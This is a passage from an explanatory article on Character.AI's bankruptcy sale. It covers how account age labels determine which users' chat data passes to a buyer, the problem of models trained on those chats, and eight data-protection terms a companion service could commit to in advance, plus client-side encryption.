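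The announcement addresses the states' complaint about children's accounts, but not their complaints about resale and deletion requests. According to the statement, Smirks and Pangs is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the old company, but unless the parties have changed the November contract, no term in it requires the buyer to maintain them. The court could add such a term. In 2025 the genetic testing company 23andMe also went through a bankruptcy sale, for which an ombudsman wrote a report of more than 200 pages, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The buyer, a non-profit led by one of 23andMe's founders, agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and honour deletion requests.

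### How the age label decides whose chats move

If the court approves the terms that Character.AI describes, an account's age label will determine whether its conversations go to the new owner. Age checks previously determined which features a user could open. A minor whom the company recorded as an adult would also lose the protection against transfer.

Character.AI has probably filed some children's data as adult data. It long took users' word for their age, and the states warned in October that this may have happened. If one minor in five had entered an adult's birth date, the 2.1 million accounts declared as minors' would be four-fifths of all minors' accounts, and about 525,000 more would be labelled as adults'. The company's age-prediction model will have found some of them, but nobody outside the company knows how many.

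Terms.law, a legal information site, suggests that if a teenager can still hold open-ended chats, the company may have marked them as an adult. A parent can correct the age and then ask the company to delete the data.

Users who have since turned 18 raise another problem. Someone who was 15 when they confided in a chatbot in 2023 is now an adult, so the company's promise to leave out the accounts of under-18 users may not cover their account. The attorneys general's objection goes further and covers chats that users created as minors. To honour it, an operator would need to know when each user turned 18, which a record stating only "over 18" doesn't show. One solution is for the checking firm to also report, as a yes-or-no answer, whether the user was already an adult when they opened the account. This would reveal slightly more about the user, but not their birth date.

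Wrong labels can affect adults too. If the model mistakes an adult for a minor, the buyer would not receive that person's chats, but the person could lose the companion. Proving their age would restore the companion but also send the chats to the buyer, and users should know this before uploading anything.

Excluding accounts doesn't remove what an AI model has already learned from them. The models are part of the sale, and Character.AI has disclosed that it trains on users' conversations. Jones warns that personal information can sometimes be recovered from a trained model. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms it had built with data from children under 13 who used its Kurbo programme. The attorneys general cite such cases in asking the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data. Destroying the models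 would be a severe remedy, because it could make the platform nearly worthless to a buyer and existing users would lose their companions. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it has records showing where the training data came from and which consents applied. The ombudsman could use these records to find out whether a narrower remedy is possible.

### Terms a service could commit to in advance

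A company close to bankruptcy has little incentive to protect data that it could sell. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *AI Weekly* page quotes Calli Schroeder, one of the center's lawyers, describing bankruptcy as an escape from "all your privacy obligations". Operators should therefore make their data commitments while the business is healthy. The time limits below are judgements, and laws that require longer retention, such as California's rule on records of serious self-harm, would override them.

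1. **Evidence of age.** The checking firm deletes document images, selfies and face templates as soon as it returns a result, and clears them from its backups within 30 days. Its contract forbids it to train software on them.

2. **Appeals.** Reviewers see evidence in a separate system that deletes it when they decide the case. Support staff never ask for documents by email or ticket.

3. **The record of the check.** The service keeps the five items and the answer about adulthood at sign-up, and deletes them with the account.

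4. **Age estimates and risk scores.** The service uses them only for safety, replaces old ones instead of building a history, and never includes them in a sale.

5. **Idle accounts.** After twelve months without a visit, the service warns the user by email and offers a copy of the chats. It deletes them 60 days later.

6. **Training.** The service trains models only on the chats of adults who have opted in, and records which chats went into each model. It can't reliably remove a conversation from a model afterwards.

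7. **Sale.** Users get 30 days' notice that names the buyer and its owners. An adult's chats move only if the user logs in and agrees, and the service deletes the rest. Chats that a user wrote as a minor do not move at all.

8. **The next owner.** The buyer accepts all these terms and must impose them on anyone it sells to. Users can enforce them in court.

The seventh term would reduce the price, because some users will refuse and many more will never see the notice. About 1.9 million 23andMe customers had asked for deletion by June 2025, less than three months after the company filed for bankruptcy. Creditors may object that the company is giving away an asset that could repay them. They would have a stronger case if the company adopted the term just before bankruptcy than if it was already in the privacy policy when users joined and lenders made their loans.

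These terms belong in the privacy policy as well as the sale contract. Since US courts consider whether a sale is consistent with the policy, a clear sentence such as "your chats will not move to a new owner unless you agree" would make it much harder to argue as Character.AI did. A court could still approve a sale that broke the promise, but only after an ombudsman's review.

Encryption would protect users even if a court allowed the service to sell their chats. The service could store each user's chats under a key that only the user's device holds, and decrypt them only while the user is talking to the companion. A buyer couldn't read the chats unless the user came back. The service could still run its crisis detection during conversations. Users who lost their phones would also lose their chats, so the service should give everyone a recovery code when they sign up.
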